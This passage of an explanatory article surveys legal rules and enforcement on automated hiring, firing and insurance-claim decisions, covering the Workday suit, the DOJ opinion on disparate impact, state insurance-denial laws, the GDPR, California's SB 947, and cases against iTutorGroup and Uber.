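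The judge also let one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, continue with a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities by using stand-ins for disability, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed another plaintiff's new claim of racial discrimination because the plaintiff hadn't asked permission to add it. These rulings don't settle whether the software discriminated, because at this stage a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the plaintiffs' account were true.

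Workday told ITPro that the claims are false and that its software assesses applicants' qualifications, not characteristics such as race or age. That would be a good answer to a claim of intentional discrimination, but a weaker one to a claim of disparate impact, which doesn't depend on the software having data on anyone's race or age. A screener that penalises a two-year gap in employment will reject more people who have been seriously ill, even if nothing in the file mentions illness.

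Workday also says that its customers make the decisions. The plaintiffs allege that its tools evaluated and ranked applicants and in some cases rejected them automatically, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026). Both accounts could be partly right if customers switched on an automatic cutoff. A trial may show who chose the settings and whether anyone looked at the rejected applications.

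### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While that case continues, the federal government has stopped bringing similar ones. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law at work, then dropped its pending disparate-impact cases and cut funding to state agencies that brought similar ones, according to National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026).

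On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The office argues that employers who fear being sued over unequal results will start making decisions based on race to avoid such results.

The guidelines date from 1978 and include a simple test. If a screening model passes 50% of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio is

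35 / 50 = 0.70

A ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer must then use a formal study to show that the screening relates to the job. That would be difficult with most language models, because hardly anyone has checked whether the applicants these models rank higher do better work.

The Justice Department would remove most of that burden. In its view, an employer would only have to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose (National Law Review, *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional*, 2026). The applicant would have to prove which practice caused the difference and identify an equally effective alternative. An employer could probably meet the first requirement by pointing out that the model compares résumés with a job description.

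The opinion binds only the EEOC, and it doesn't change the statute or stop private and state lawsuits. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Title VII Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026), it also doesn't cover age discrimination, so it doesn't apply to Mobley's age claim. Some states have been strengthening their own disparate-impact laws, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. But an applicant now has to find a lawyer or a willing state agency, and most rejected applicants don't know what the software did to other applicants.

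Even the 1978 test would miss the small differences by name that researchers have measured. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B advanced about 40.5% of applicants with White-sounding names and 43.5% of those with Black-sounding names, a ratio of 0.93. The test is more likely to flag a model that relies on something like employment gaps, which can affect one group much more than another.

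### Insurance claims

The most specific rules are for American health insurance. Laws in Arizona, Georgia, Iowa, Utah and Washington let software approve care, but only a clinician may deny it as medically unnecessary. California has had a similar law since 2025.

These laws cover denials based on medical necessity, which accounted for only 5% of the denial reasons in KFF's HealthCare.gov figures. An insurer can often still let software deny a claim because of a missing form or an excluded service. The laws matter more in prior authorisation, where disputes are usually about medical necessity.

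State insurance laws don't apply to health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, because a federal law on employee benefits, ERISA, exempts those plans. They cover most Americans with insurance from a large employer. A worker in Phoenix may therefore lack state protections that her neighbour has, even if the same insurer processes both of their claims. Medicare Advantage plans follow federal rules, which require a physician or other suitable professional to review a denial based on medical necessity.

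A law about outright denials may also fail to cover downcoding, in which an insurer pays a doctor for a cheaper treatment than the one given, for example by paying for a long and complicated appointment as a routine visit. Indiana limits the use of AI for downcoding.

Hardly any rules require a person to decide property and car insurance claims. State laws on claims handling generally require an insurer to investigate reasonably before it refuses to pay, and to explain a refusal. In a 2023 model bulletin, since adopted by many states, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) told insurers to manage the risks of AI and reminded them that existing law applies to decisions made with it. Neither these laws nor the bulletin requires a person to decide. Several states' laws expressly allow automated systems to reach the "final resolution" of claims for insured phones, under a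 licensed adjuster's supervision.

If a model denies a homeowner's claim, the homeowner could argue that reading a file isn't a reasonable investigation. That argument might succeed if the claim was for a burst pipe that nobody inspected, but probably not if the claim arrived after the policy had expired. A failed Florida bill would have required a qualified person to make the decision to deny a claim, in property as well as health insurance.

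In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR applies to insurance claims too, and its limits are tighter for health data. An insurer needs the claimant's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest before it can automate a decision based on medical records. The AI Act's high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not private insurers' handling of claims.

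Germany's data protection law lets an insurer automate a decision under a policy if the decision gives the customer what they asked for. It also lets insurers automate decisions on medical bills with binding fee rates, but if the insurer doesn't pay in full, the customer can ask for a person to intervene.

### Cost, notice and the federal government

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed California's 2025 bill, arguing that treating contractors like employees would make it harder and more expensive for small businesses to use them, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. In his veto message, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", as quoted in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

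The objection to SB 7's notices had merit. The bill defined automated systems so broadly that many scheduling and call-tracking tools would have counted, and workers who get a notice about every tool will soon stop reading them. The objection is much weaker against human review of dismissals. A company that dismisses 25 people a year and spends two hours reviewing each case needs 50 hours, a little over one working week. SB 947 kept the review but dropped the advance notices and the coverage of contractors.

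Leaving out contractors saved small firms money, but it also excluded gig workers, who have provided nearly all the evidence of dismissal by software. The EU directive protects gig workers but not people in ordinary office jobs.

Companies that operate nationally complain about having to follow different rules in each state, and the Trump administration has taken their side. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order he criticised Colorado's law in particular, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

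An executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress or a court can override one, and National Law Review still described "federal inaction" on AI after Newsom signed SB 947. Insurance laws may be harder to override than employment laws. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law doesn't override state insurance regulation unless that law specifically relates to insurance. A federal law on AI that didn't mention insurers might therefore override a state's rules on hiring software but not its rules on medical denials.

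### What enforcement has shown so far

In the clearest American case of automatic rejection, the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, for setting a very simple program to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant found out by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. In 2023 the company denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $365,000 to settle, less than $1,825 for each of the more than 200 rejected applicants the EEOC counted. The EEOC still pursues intentional discrimination cases like this one.

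New York City's experience shows how little a notice law can achieve without effective enforcement. In a study published in 2024, researchers checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer can decide for itself that its tool isn't covered. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors had found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

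An agency that waits for complaints will hear about very few violations, since applicants who never received a notice don't know they have grounds to complain. The city received only two complaints in about two years. Laws that require a person to make the decision have a similar weakness, because people outside the company can't tell whether anyone reviewed a rejection.

The largest penalty so far is the €825 million that the Dutch regulator imposed on Uber under the GDPR, which Uber is appealing. For comparison, suppose SB 947 had applied to the 126 drivers whom Uber deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021, and each case had counted as one violation. The civil penalty would have been

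126 × $500 = $63,000

The Dutch fine also covered temporary suspensions over several years, so the two amounts aren't for the same conduct. But a company the size of Uber could easily pay the smaller one without changing its practices. A group complaint also supported the drivers in the Dutch case, whereas an applicant rejected by a model usually doesn't know anyone else it rejected.
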